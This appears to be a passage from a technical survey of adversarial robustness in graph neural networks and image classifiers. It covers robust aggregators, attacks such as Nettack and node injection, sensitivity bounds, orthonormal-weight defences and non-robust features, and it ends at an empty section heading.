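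A trimmed mean discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. To break it, the attacker needs more bad values than the trimmed mean discards at one end, so its breakdown point is just above $\alpha$.

### An example with limited values

No node in a real graph has an infinite value, so a more realistic example limits what each node can contribute. Let the target and its true neighbours make up $n$ nodes, each contributing $+1$ towards the correct class. The attacker adds $k$ neighbours that contribute $-s$ each. The mean is then

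$$\frac{n-ks}{n+k}$$

It becomes negative, which means a wrong answer, when $k>n/s$. The table gives the smallest number of added edges that makes the mean or the median negative:

| Links of the target | Mean, $s=1$ | Mean, $s=3$ | Mean, $s=6$ | Median, any $s>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 20 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 21 |

Nodes with few links are the easiest to fool because the number of false edges an attacker needs grows in proportion to the node's number of links, $n$. Consistent with this, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues found in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) that when the attacker may change as many edges as the target has, attacks fool the same share of nodes with one link as of nodes with five. This is only weak evidence that the mean in particular is at fault, since the number of false edges needed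 to break a median also grows with $n$.

The example also shows why adding edges does more damage than deleting them. Deleting a true neighbour lowers the sum by 1, while adding a false one lowers it by $s$. If all the original terms in the sum have the same sign, no number of deletions can change the sign of the sum. With $s=1$ both changes lower the sum equally, so adding an edge lowers it more only if the attacker finds a node with unusually strong evidence for another class. This is easy on Cora, where the attacker has more than 2,000 papers to choose from.

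The further a neighbour lies from the others, the more it shifts the mean, without limit. Attackers therefore do best by connecting the target to nodes very unlike it. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that false edges tend to join papers with few words in common. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann ran Nettack against one node and found that once about a quarter of its neighbours were false, the average representation lay outside the region spanned by the true neighbours.

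A GCN's degree weights change the thresholds. Suppose a target has four links, its neighbours also have four links each, and an attacker adds one false edge. In a plain mean, the newly linked paper flips the answer if $s$ is above 5. In a GCN layer, a neighbour's weight falls with the square root of its degree, so the threshold is 3.8 for a paper that had only one link before the attack and almost 16 for a paper with 50. The weights therefore favour attackers who use papers with few links. They also make a median easier to break if it uses them. With one-link papers, the attacker in this example has more than half of the total weight after four false edges instead of five.

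### Replacing the mean

If the mean is the weak point, a GCN with a different aggregator should be harder to fool. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the weighted mean with a median or a trimmed mean, applied separately to each dimension of the representations. They left the rest of the network unchanged and ran the same Nettack test as on the GCN. The table shows the robustness score, out of a maximum of 15. Direct attacks change the target's own edges, while indirect attacks change only edges elsewhere.

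| Graph and attack | Weighted mean (GCN) | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, direct | 2.05 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML, direct | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer, direct | 1.98 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| PubMed, direct | 1.14 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Cora, indirect | 9.50 | 11.53 | 11.52 |
| Cora-ML, indirect | 10.08 | 11.55 | 11.62 |
| Citeseer, indirect | 7.81 | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| PubMed, indirect | 9.12 | 11.79 | 11.89 |

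The median improved every score without reducing accuracy on the unaltered graphs. The trimmed mean unsurprisingly did about as well, since it discarded 45% of the values at each end and so equals the median when there are ten or fewer values.

Still, most of the damage from the direct attack remained. The GCN is 86.6% accurate on unaltered Cora data, so it would misclassify about 13% of papers even if the attack had no effect. Against that baseline, the median recovers only about 23% of the lost accuracy on Cora, and between 19% and 27% on the other three graphs. For indirect attacks it recovers more than half. The median recovers less from direct attacks partly because five false edges are enough to break it at any paper with four links or fewer, which includes most papers in Cora.

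Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann designed the Soft Medoid, an aggregator that is easier to train than a median. The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The Soft Medoid is a weighted average in which point $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-D_i/T}$, where $D_i$ is its total distance to the other points. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the weights fall more sharply with distance, so the result approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches zero and the ordinary mean as $T$ grows.

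They proved that the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of 1/2 at any finite temperature. A simple case shows why. Put $n$ honest points in one place and $k$ false points together at a distance $p$. Each honest point has a total distance of $kp$ and each false point $np$, so a false point's weight relative to an honest one is

$$e^{-(n-k)p/T}$$

If $k<n$, a false point's weight shrinks much faster than $p$ grows, so a very distant false point ends up with no influence. A nearby one can still have substantial weight. With five honest points, one false point and $T=1$, the false point has 0.03% of an honest point's weight at distance 2, but 67% at distance 0.1.

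Any robust aggregator has very little information to use when a paper has only one or two links, so they first applied graph diffusion, which connects each node to others that a random walk from it often reaches. They then measured robustness by randomised smoothing, which classifies 10,000 randomly altered copies of the graph, takes a majority vote and uses the votes to calculate a number of changes that provably can't alter the result. These are their results on Cora-ML. The last column sums the share of nodes with guaranteed correct answers over feature attacks of different sizes.

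| Network | Accuracy | Added edges provably withstood, average | Score for feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 0.25 | 5.73 |
| GCN with diffusion | 83.5% | 0.25 | 5.80 |
| APPNP | 84.1% | 0.47 | 5.57 |
| Diffusion and median | 80.1% | 0.41 | 4.66 |
| Diffusion and medoid | 72.4% | 0.73 | 1.98 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3% | 0.66 | 5.07 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0% | 0.89 | 2.90 |

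Diffusion alone didn't help, but diffusion with the Soft Medoid more than tripled the number of added edges that the network provably withstood. The guaranteed number is still below one, although the true number may be higher. Real attacks showed a similar improvement. Nettack, which chose its edges using an ordinary GCN, failed on 18% of targets when the network was a GCN and on 62% when it used the Soft Medoid with $T=0.2$.

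APPNP is an undefended GNN that computes a prediction for each node and then averages the predictions over a wide neighbourhood. Yet it withstood slightly more added edges than the network with diffusion and a median, and it was more accurate. How widely a network averages can therefore matter as much as whether it uses a mean.

The last column shows that the aggregators most resistant to added edges were the easiest to fool by changing features. This is probably because a mean dilutes a change to one node's features, whereas a medoid copies a single node's representation and so passes on any change to that node in full.

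The Soft Median, which Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues introduced with their PR-BCD attack, is a variant that takes less computation because it weights each neighbour by its distance from the median of the neighbourhood and doesn't need the distances between all pairs of neighbours. When they altered 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, choosing them to fool a GCN, the GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5%. The accuracy of PPRGo, a GNN that averages once over a wide neighbourhood, fell from 82.6% to 70.0%, but only from 82.1% to 77.0% when the Soft Median replaced its average.

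The difference was larger still on a graph of 111 million papers. An attack that changed one edge for every four the target node had fooled the ordinary PPRGo about 90% of the time and the Soft Median version about 30% of the time. The gap widened mostly because the ordinary network was far more fragile than on small graphs, while the defended one was about as robust as before.

### Attacks designed for the defence

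Nettack looks for edges that would fool a network that averages, so its failure against a median doesn't show how the median would fare against edges chosen to fool it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore wrote a separate attack, known as an adaptive attack, for each defence they tested. They sorted 49 published defences into types and, before running any experiments, picked seven that covered the range of types. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence.

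On average, the adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% compared with attacks designed for a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN that the researchers had tuned just as carefully.

Of the seven defences, only the Soft Median, combined with diffusion, replaces the aggregator. Attacking it takes some care because a node that isn't yet a neighbour has no distance from the neighbourhood's median, so the attacker has no gradient for adding it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore computed that distance for every node during the search. They started from edges that already worked against a GCN, then tested the result on the unmodified defence.

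The Soft Median was one of the two best-performing defences and remained more robust than the GCN in some settings, but by less than the original tests had suggested. Even this margin may be overstated for attacks on single nodes. The strongest attack against most of the other defences was to try every possible edge at each step, but the researchers didn't use it on the Soft Median because it would have taken too long. They also didn't test Chen and colleagues' median or the Soft Medoid, so the Nettack results for those two still come from edges chosen to fool other networks. The guarantees from randomised smoothing don't depend on any attack, but they apply to the majority vote over altered graphs, not to a single run of the network.

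The successful attacks on the Soft Median looked different from attacks on a GCN. They deleted more edges, and when they targeted single nodes they added neighbours with more similar features. Simple arithmetic accounts for both changes. Suppose that the attacker in the earlier example deletes $a$ true neighbours and adds $k$ false ones, with $s>1$. The mean becomes negative when

$$a+ks>n$$

and the median when

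$$a+k\ge n$$

Adding one edge is as effective as deleting $s$ edges when a graph neural network takes the mean over a node's neighbours. If the network uses the median instead, adding an edge is only as effective as deleting one, so an attacker has no reason to prefer adding.

Added neighbours that resemble the true ones can change the prediction because the true neighbours don't all support the same class. Suppose that a target and its four neighbours contribute 2, 1, 0.2, −0.5 and −1, and that a positive result gives the correct class. The mean is 0.34 and the median is 0.2, so both are correct. The attacker then adds a neighbour that contributes −0.6, which is less extreme than one of the true values. The median falls to −0.15 and gives the wrong class, while the mean stays positive at 0.18. A median limits how far an extreme value can move the result, but when the true values are split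 between positive and negative, even a small move can change the predicted class.

### How much of the fragility averaging explains

A robust aggregator can fail in two ways. If false neighbours outnumber the true ones, most of its evidence is false, and no rule for combining neighbours could prevent the failure without other information, such as the target's own features. If the false neighbours are a minority and the network still fails, extreme values can't be the whole explanation. The similar neighbours that worked against the Soft Median suggest that the second kind of failure also happens, although Mujkanovic and colleagues don't report how often the false neighbours were a minority. DeepWalk is further evidence that averaging is only part of the cause. It has no aggregation layers, yet Nettack's edges fooled it almost as often as they fooled a GCN.

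The breakdown point is also a crude measure for real graphs. It assumes that false values can be infinitely large, and it ignores how strong the available false evidence is and how close the target is to the boundary between classes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues caution that even the best possible breakdown point doesn't prove that a network is robust. In their tests, an attack moved the nodes' representations inside a network only 20% less with the Soft Median than with a GCN's weighted sum.

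The common aggregators also have the same breakdown point, since one unbounded value breaks a sum or a maximum as easily as a mean. In the example with limited values, a sum changes sign at the same number of false edges as a mean. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that determines whether any change within a budget can alter a prediction. It can test networks that use any of the three aggregators, without relying on a particular attack. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) derives guarantees for sum, average and maximum pooling in graph classification. The safest of these depends on the graph and the type of attack.

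Recent designs still treat aggregation as a weak point, but some add other defences. *GJDNet* (2026) reduces the weight of neighbours that look too different from the target, with a threshold set by the mean or median similarity in the neighbourhood. It also stabilises the regions of representation space that the network assigns to each class, which should help against changes too small for the aggregator to filter out. *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) replaces the mean with an expectile, an average that can give more weight to values on one side of the centre than on the other. This makes aggregation more flexible, but one unbounded value can still move an expectile arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is no better than that of the mean.

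On the evidence so far, averaging explains why one very different neighbour can do so much damage, and why attackers usually add edges. It explains less of the damage from several false edges at once, since most of that damage remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the mean.

### The comparison with ordinary networks

Each neuron in an ordinary network also computes a weighted sum, which has the same low breakdown point as a mean. *Beyond Weighted Summation* (2026) replaces this sum with a more robust learned function. But an image classifier has a fixed number of inputs, and each pixel has a limited range, so an attacker can change the terms of the sum but can't add new ones. In a GNN, each added edge inserts a new vector, which the attacker can choose from all the nodes in the graph.

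A high breakdown point also doesn't prevent the usual image attack, which makes every value slightly wrong. The median can tolerate a few values that are very wrong, but if an attacker lowers every value by $\varepsilon$, the median falls by exactly $\varepsilon$, and so does the mean. The same is true on a graph when an attacker makes small changes to the continuous features of a whole neighbourhood.

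The closest match on images to adding a false edge is an attack that changes a few pixels by any amount. The attacker is still limited to the range from black to white and has to overwrite part of the picture, whereas adding a false edge leaves all the true neighbours in place.

Ordinary networks sometimes average vectors from outside sources during training. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages their updates. A dishonest participant can submit an extreme update, much as an attacker on a graph adds an extreme neighbour. The remedy is also similar. *Beyond Weighted Summation* cites work that made federated learning more resilient by replacing the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

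## How a perturbation spreads through layers

Each layer of a GCN passes information one step along the edges, so a change at one node can reach every node within as many steps as the network has layers. In a linearised GCN with $L$ layers, the scores are $\hat{A}^L X W$. If an attacker changes the features of node $u$ by $\delta$, the scores of node $v$ change by

$$[\hat{A}^L]_{vu}\;\delta W$$

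The entry $[\hat{A}^L]_{vu}$ is therefore the influence of $u$ on $v$. It sums all $L$-step walks between the two nodes, including walks that use self-loops, and gives less weight to walks through well-connected nodes. In a real GCN, ReLUs that output zero block some of these walks, but a ReLU never enlarges a change.

### Paths and hubs

Take a long chain of papers, each linked to the one before and the one after. Counting its edge to itself, every paper has degree 3, so every nonzero entry of $\hat{A}$ is 1/3. Nine walks of two steps start at each paper. Three of them end where they started, two end at each neighbour, and one ends at each paper two steps away. The same counting gives the influence for deeper networks:

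| Distance between papers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the paper itself) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Extra layers extend the reach of a change, but little of it arrives at the far end.

A hub spreads a change to more nodes, but with less effect on each. Suppose 99 papers each have a single link, all to the same survey article. With two layers, each of these papers has an influence of 0.255 on itself and 0.005 on each of the others, and the survey has an influence of 0.036 on each of them. An attacker who edits the survey reaches all 99 papers at once, but needs a change about seven times as large to move any one of them as far as a direct edit would. Editing another of the 99 papers to get the same effect takes a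 change 51 times as large as the direct edit.

Adding a false edge to a hub also has little effect, because a GCN gives hubs little weight as neighbours. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks possible false edges by multiplying the edge's weight by the dissimilarity of the two nodes.

In a GCN, aggregation alone cannot amplify a feature change measured over the whole graph, although researchers often describe message passing as amplifying perturbations. The eigenvalues of $\hat{A}$ lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by $\hat{A}$ never increases the Frobenius norm of a change. A single node can still change by more than any of its neighbors did. If an attacker makes the same small change to all 99 papers around the survey, aggregation in one layer moves the survey's representation by seven times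 that amount. The true evidence from those papers is also multiplied by seven, so the survey's classification is not necessarily easier to change.

### Why attacks through neighbours need more changes

Powers of $\hat{A}$ also explain why Nettack fooled far fewer targets when it could alter only their neighbours. Suppose every paper has four links and the links form no loops. If the attacker links the target directly to a false paper, two layers give that paper a weight of 0.056 in the target's result and its four original neighbours 0.030 each, for a total of 0.177. If the attacker instead links the false paper to one of the target's neighbours, the false paper has a weight of only 0.030, and its original neighbours are too far from the target to contribute.

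If every true paper contributes 1 towards the correct class, and the false papers and their neighbours each contribute −6, one direct edge is enough to change the predicted class. Changing it through neighbours takes five edges, because each edge brings in less false evidence and edges added to the same neighbour dilute one another. The direct edge's advantage depends on homophily, since the false paper's neighbours must also support the wrong class.

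### Injected nodes as relays

An attacker can also create new walks by adding nodes. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) presents an attack called PEA that injects nodes after training. By default the new nodes have no features, so they only relay information from other nodes. In the first layer, a new node collects information from the nodes it is linked to, and in the second it passes the mixture back to them.

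For a two-layer linear GCN, let $B$ hold the weights of the new edges in the normalised adjacency matrix, with a row for each original node and a column for each injected one. The outputs of the original nodes then change by

$$BB^\top H, \qquad H = XW$$

Kohli and Sikdar proved that, for a given Frobenius norm of $B$, the largest change comes from weighting each original node by its entry in the leading eigenvector of $HH^\top$. This eigenvector captures the strongest pattern shared by the nodes' scores, and the relay sends that pattern back to all of them. An attacker without access to the weights can't compute $H$, so PEA computes the eigenvector from the network's outputs $Z$ instead, which it gets with a single query.

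The experiments include two useful comparisons: random edge weights, and weights from the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix. These are the drops in the accuracy of a linear GCN, in percentage points:

| Graph and injected nodes | PEA | Random weights | Adjacency eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Cora, 5% | 41.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Cora, 10% | 58.7 | 56.4 | 0.4 |
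| PubMed, 1% | 6.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| PubMed, 5% | 35.5 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| PubMed, 10% | 42.1 | 38.5 | 0.2 |

Following the graph's own eigenvector is almost harmless, probably because it concentrates the new edges on a few well-connected nodes. Random weights cause most of the damage that PEA does, and slightly more than PEA at the smallest budget in the table. Most of the damage therefore comes from creating many new walks at once, and the alignment adds a modest amount.

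PEA did far more damage when it could write directly into the normalised matrix. Two injected nodes then cut accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%. Larger budgets gave the same figure, which suggests that the model was putting almost every paper in one class. This version of the attack bypasses normalisation, which usually shrinks a node's weights as it gains edges. It also relies on fractional edge weights, which there is no reason to allow in a citation network. Kohli and Sikdar recommend filtering the input, so their strongest results are evidence more about software that doesn't check its input than about ordinary GCNs.

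### Limits on how far the output can move

If aggregation doesn't enlarge a feature change, the weight matrices must do it. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Following a feature change $\Delta X$ through the layers gives

$$\|\Delta Z\|_F \le \|\Delta X\|_F\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_2$$

A sensitivity bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If every layer has a norm of 2, the output change is at most 4 times the input change for two layers and 256 times for eight.

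Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a version that includes the graph. They define vulnerability as the probability that a change within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. For feature changes, this probability is at most

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon\,\hat{w}_G}{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_\infty$$

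The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each node's features. The norm $\|W^{(i)}\|_\infty$ measures how much layer $i$ can enlarge the largest entry of a representation. The walk factor $\hat{w}_G$ is the largest total, over all nodes, of the walks of $L-1$ steps that start at a node, weighted by the degrees along the way. Each extra layer therefore adds a norm to the product and a step to the walks.

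Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks are harder to carry out on sparse graphs because these have fewer walks. The linear calculation suggests that uneven degrees matter more than density. If all nodes have the same degree, the influences on each node add up to exactly 1, whether that degree is 3 or 300. The total was about 7 for the survey with 99 single-link neighbours.

The probability in the definition also adds little, because the proof obtains $\gamma$ by bounding the largest possible change in the output and dividing by $\sigma$. On a fixed graph, if $\gamma$ is below 1, no permitted change can move the output by $\sigma$, so the true probability is zero. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

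Changed edges need a different argument, because they alter $\hat{A}$ itself and every layer uses $\hat{A}$. Let $E$ be the difference between the new and old normalised matrices. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, use the fact that $\hat{A}^K$ changes by at most $K\|E\|_2$. Kenlay (2022), in *Robustness analysis of graph-based machine learning*, extended this to a GCN with ReLUs:

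$$\|\Delta Z\|_F \le L\,\|E\|_2\,\|X\|_F\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_2$$

Abbahaddou and colleagues also give a bound for edge perturbations, but theirs contains the square of the product of the weight norms. For a two-layer network with weight norms of 3, the weights and depth contribute a factor of 18 to Kenlay's bound and 171 to theirs. Both bounds describe the same kind of network, so the difference comes from the proofs.

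Kenlay and colleagues also showed that $\|E\|_2$ can't exceed the largest total absolute change in any one row of the matrix. That change is small when the changed edges join well-connected nodes and don't cluster around one of them. Suppose an edge is added between two papers whose neighbours have four links each. The limit is 0.27 if the two papers also have four links each, and 0.03 if they have 99. This agrees with the finding that well-connected targets are harder to fool with a few edges.

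### Keeping the weights small

These bounds suggest a defence: train the network so that its weight matrices can't stretch anything. Abbahaddou and colleagues did this with GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves lengths, so its spectral norm is 1 and the product of the norms stays at 1 however many layers there are. In each forward pass, GCORN repeatedly applies a correction whose simplest form is

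$$W \leftarrow W\left(I+\tfrac{1}{2}(I-W^\top W)\right)$$

If $W$ shrinks vectors in some direction to 0.8 of their length, one correction raises this factor to 0.944 and a second to 0.995. This doesn't match the bound perfectly, because the bound for features uses $\|W\|_\infty$, which can be as large as 4 for a 16-by-16 orthonormal matrix.

Small weights alone don't make a classifier robust. Halving the last weight matrix halves the effect of every attack, but it also halves every margin, so the predictions stay the same. A constraint on the weights helps only if training can still produce large margins under it.

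The tests suggest that it can. On unaltered Cora, GCORN's accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 79.2% for a GCN. The table shows accuracy after four attacks on features. The large graph is again the one with about 169,000 papers.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GCORN | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GCORN | Large graph, GCN | Large graph, GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, scale 0.5 | 68.4 | 77.1 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
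| Random noise, scale 1 | 41.7 | 57.6 | 38.2 | 57.3 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| PGD | 54.1 | 71.1 | 52.3 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| Nettack, 40 targets | 60.9 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 77.5 | 49.2 | 55.8 |

GCORN did better in every case, but its gain on the large graph was under one point except against Nettack. At scale 1, the random noise hurt the GCN on Cora more than PGD did, so the noise was not small.

GCORN also helped against changed edges, where it was the most accurate of seven models in 8 of 12 tests. After Mettack, a poisoning attack, changed 10% of Citeseer's edges, GCORN was 73.7% accurate and a GCN 63.2%. But against the same attack on PubMed, GCORN reached 71.8% and GNNGuard 84.8%, so filtering out suspicious edges can evidently protect a model better than limiting how much the weights amplify their effect.

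Part of this defence comes from ordinary networks. Parseval regularisation, an older method for image classifiers, adds a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthonormality. When Abbahaddou and colleagues applied it to a GCN, accuracy on Cora under PGD attack rose from 54.1% to 68.6%, close to GCORN's 71.1%.

### Initial weights and training time

Weights depend on where training starts and how long it lasts. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, put both into a sensitivity bound. For an ordinary network with $T$ layers after $t$ epochs (passes through the training data), the output moves by at most

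$$\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right)$$

where $W_0^{(i)}$ holds the initial weights of layer $i$ and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights that training is approaching. For feature attacks on a GCN, the bound is the same expression multiplied by a sum over walks. In both kinds of network the weight norms control how much a change can grow, and the graph determines where it goes.

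The factor $2^t$ makes this bound extremely loose. After 100 epochs, a two-layer network has a factor of $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. The bracket is only an upper estimate of the norm of the trained weights, which can be measured directly after training. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate allows much slower growth. They also prove that if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the influence of the initial weights fades during training. A deep network's loss doesn't have this shape, so theory doesn't settle whether longer training makes the network more fragile.

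Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer, ten times for each setting, and attacked them by changing 10% to 40% of the edges. As training went on, accuracy on the unaltered graph rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then declined. Stopping training near the peak in accuracy under attack would lower accuracy on the unaltered graph only slightly.

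A larger spread in the random initial weights also made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points with 30% or 40% of the edges changed. Scaling up two other kinds of initial weights had the same effect.

The largest effect was in an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits. Common initialisation methods gave similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but under a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the best and worst differed in accuracy by around 60 points. This fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that, away from the training images, networks keep some of the steep random gradients they started with. The same could happen in a GCN, which usually trains on few labelled nodes. However, these experiments don't distinguish the effect of leftover gradients from that of a simple difference in the size of the final weights.

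### Robustness on new graphs

Weight norms also appear in theory about a separate problem, whether a network that resists attacks on its training graphs will resist them on new ones. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for graph classification. In PAC-Bayesian analysis, if adding random noise to the trained weights barely changes the network's outputs, the error rate on the training data is a more reliable guide to the error rate on new data. In this paper, both rates count a graph as an error if any permitted attack on it succeeds.

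An earlier bound of this type for GCNs grew with the width of the hidden layers. Liang and colleagues observe that a network with $K$ classes has only $K$ outputs, so to first order, at most $K$ independent directions of change in each weight matrix affect the outputs. They replace the leading width factor with $K$ by concentrating on these directions. For a network with 256 hidden features and two classes, this reduces the factor from 256 to 2.

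The result is purely theoretical and explains little about how a changed edge spreads. It allows the attacker to replace the adjacency matrix with any other, and the proof relies only on normalisation keeping the new matrix's spectral norm at or below 1. The bound can therefore differ between one false edge and a completely rewired graph only through the error rate on the training graphs.

### How close the bounds come to real attacks

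A small upper bound on a network's sensitivity guarantees that the network is stable, but a large one shows only that it could be fragile, because the true worst case may be far below the bound. An attack gives a lower bound, since the worst case must be at least as bad as the damage the attack does.

In the five-paper example, adding the edge between papers 1 and 5 changes the table of scores by 0.54 in the Frobenius norm. Kenlay's bound allows 1.90, which is 3.5 times as much, even though there is only one layer and the weights have no effect. Adding 10,000 unlinked papers to the graph, each containing one word, leaves the edge's effect unchanged but raises the bound to 78, because $\|X\|_F$ counts every paper. More layers make the bound looser still, because it multiplies their norms as if each layer stretched the change as much as possible. Kenlay suspects that the GCN bound is loose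 in practice and values it mainly for identifying what affects stability.

Another source of slack is that these edge bounds cover every possible table of features, whereas an attacker who changes edges has to work with the features that are there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore calculate the average change over a distribution of features. For a linear filter and one feature, it is exactly

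$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_g x\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(E_g K E_g^\top\right)$$

where $x$ lists the feature's value at each node, $E_g$ is the change in the filter (for a two-layer linear GCN, the change in $\hat{A}^2$), and $K$ records how large the values are at each node and how they vary together. The formula distinguishes between edges that a worst-case bound treats alike. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose edges for an attack, which moved representations further on average than existing methods and also reduced accuracy more. For networks with several layers they again have only an upper bound, with the weight norms multiplied together.

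Bounds can come much closer to real attacks if they are computed from the actual weights and neighbourhoods. Zügner and Günnemann's method does this for word flips. With 12 flips allowed, it left only about a fifth of Cora-ML's nodes and a sixth of Citeseer's neither proved safe nor successfully attacked.

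## Non-robust features and superposition in ordinary networks

Sensitivity bounds and the linear explanation cannot explain why training produces networks that depend on easily altered patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns predict the correct label on normal data, so training for accuracy rewards a network for using them. A later explanation is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

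### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

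A useful feature is also robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

For a non-robust feature, this second average is negative. The feature predicts the label on normal data, but a small change to the input can reverse its correlation with the label.

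An invented example shows why a network would use such a feature. Suppose each image has two independent measurements. The coarse one averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The faint one averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After scaling, the coarse measurement has a usefulness of 0.89 and the faint one 0.98, so the faint one predicts the class better. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.12 reduces the coarse one's usefulness to 0.79 and the faint one's to $-0.20$.

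If the measurements follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 4 for the coarse measurement and 250 for the faint one. A typical image in the positive class scores $4\times1+250\times0.1=29$. Lowering the faint measurement by 0.12 reduces the score by 30, to −1, which changes the answer. If a classifier used only the coarse measurement, changing its answer would require shifting that measurement by about 1. However, it would misclassify 2.3% of normal images, while the classifier that uses both measurements makes almost no mistakes.

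Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a general version of this setting, adversarial training makes the classifier treat the faint measurements as noisier than they are, and so rely on them less. In real images, non-robust features usually look like noise to a person. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds them in medical scans as well as in everyday photographs.

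### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the fragility, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list and delete these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, such as a photograph of a cat, they recorded the activations in the last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until it produced nearly the same activations, and labeled the result "cat". Any features that the robust network ignores come from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label.

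They trained a new ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the filtered images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with $\varepsilon$ limiting the Euclidean length of the attacker's change:

| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
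| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The same training method produced a far more robust network when only the images changed. Different architectures gave the same results, so the filtered images don't just encode the weights of the network that filtered them.

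The robustness is limited, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a network trained on filtered images against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The network classified 14.4% of images correctly under PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images.

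Crawford and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the shortfall. When they used the newly trained network itself as a filter, the resulting images looked much more like those from an ordinary network than like those from a robust one. The new network had apparently rebuilt non-robust features from the filtered images. A network's features therefore depend on how it processes images as well as on their content, so cleaning the data can't fully control which features it learns.

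### Training on images with the attacker's labels

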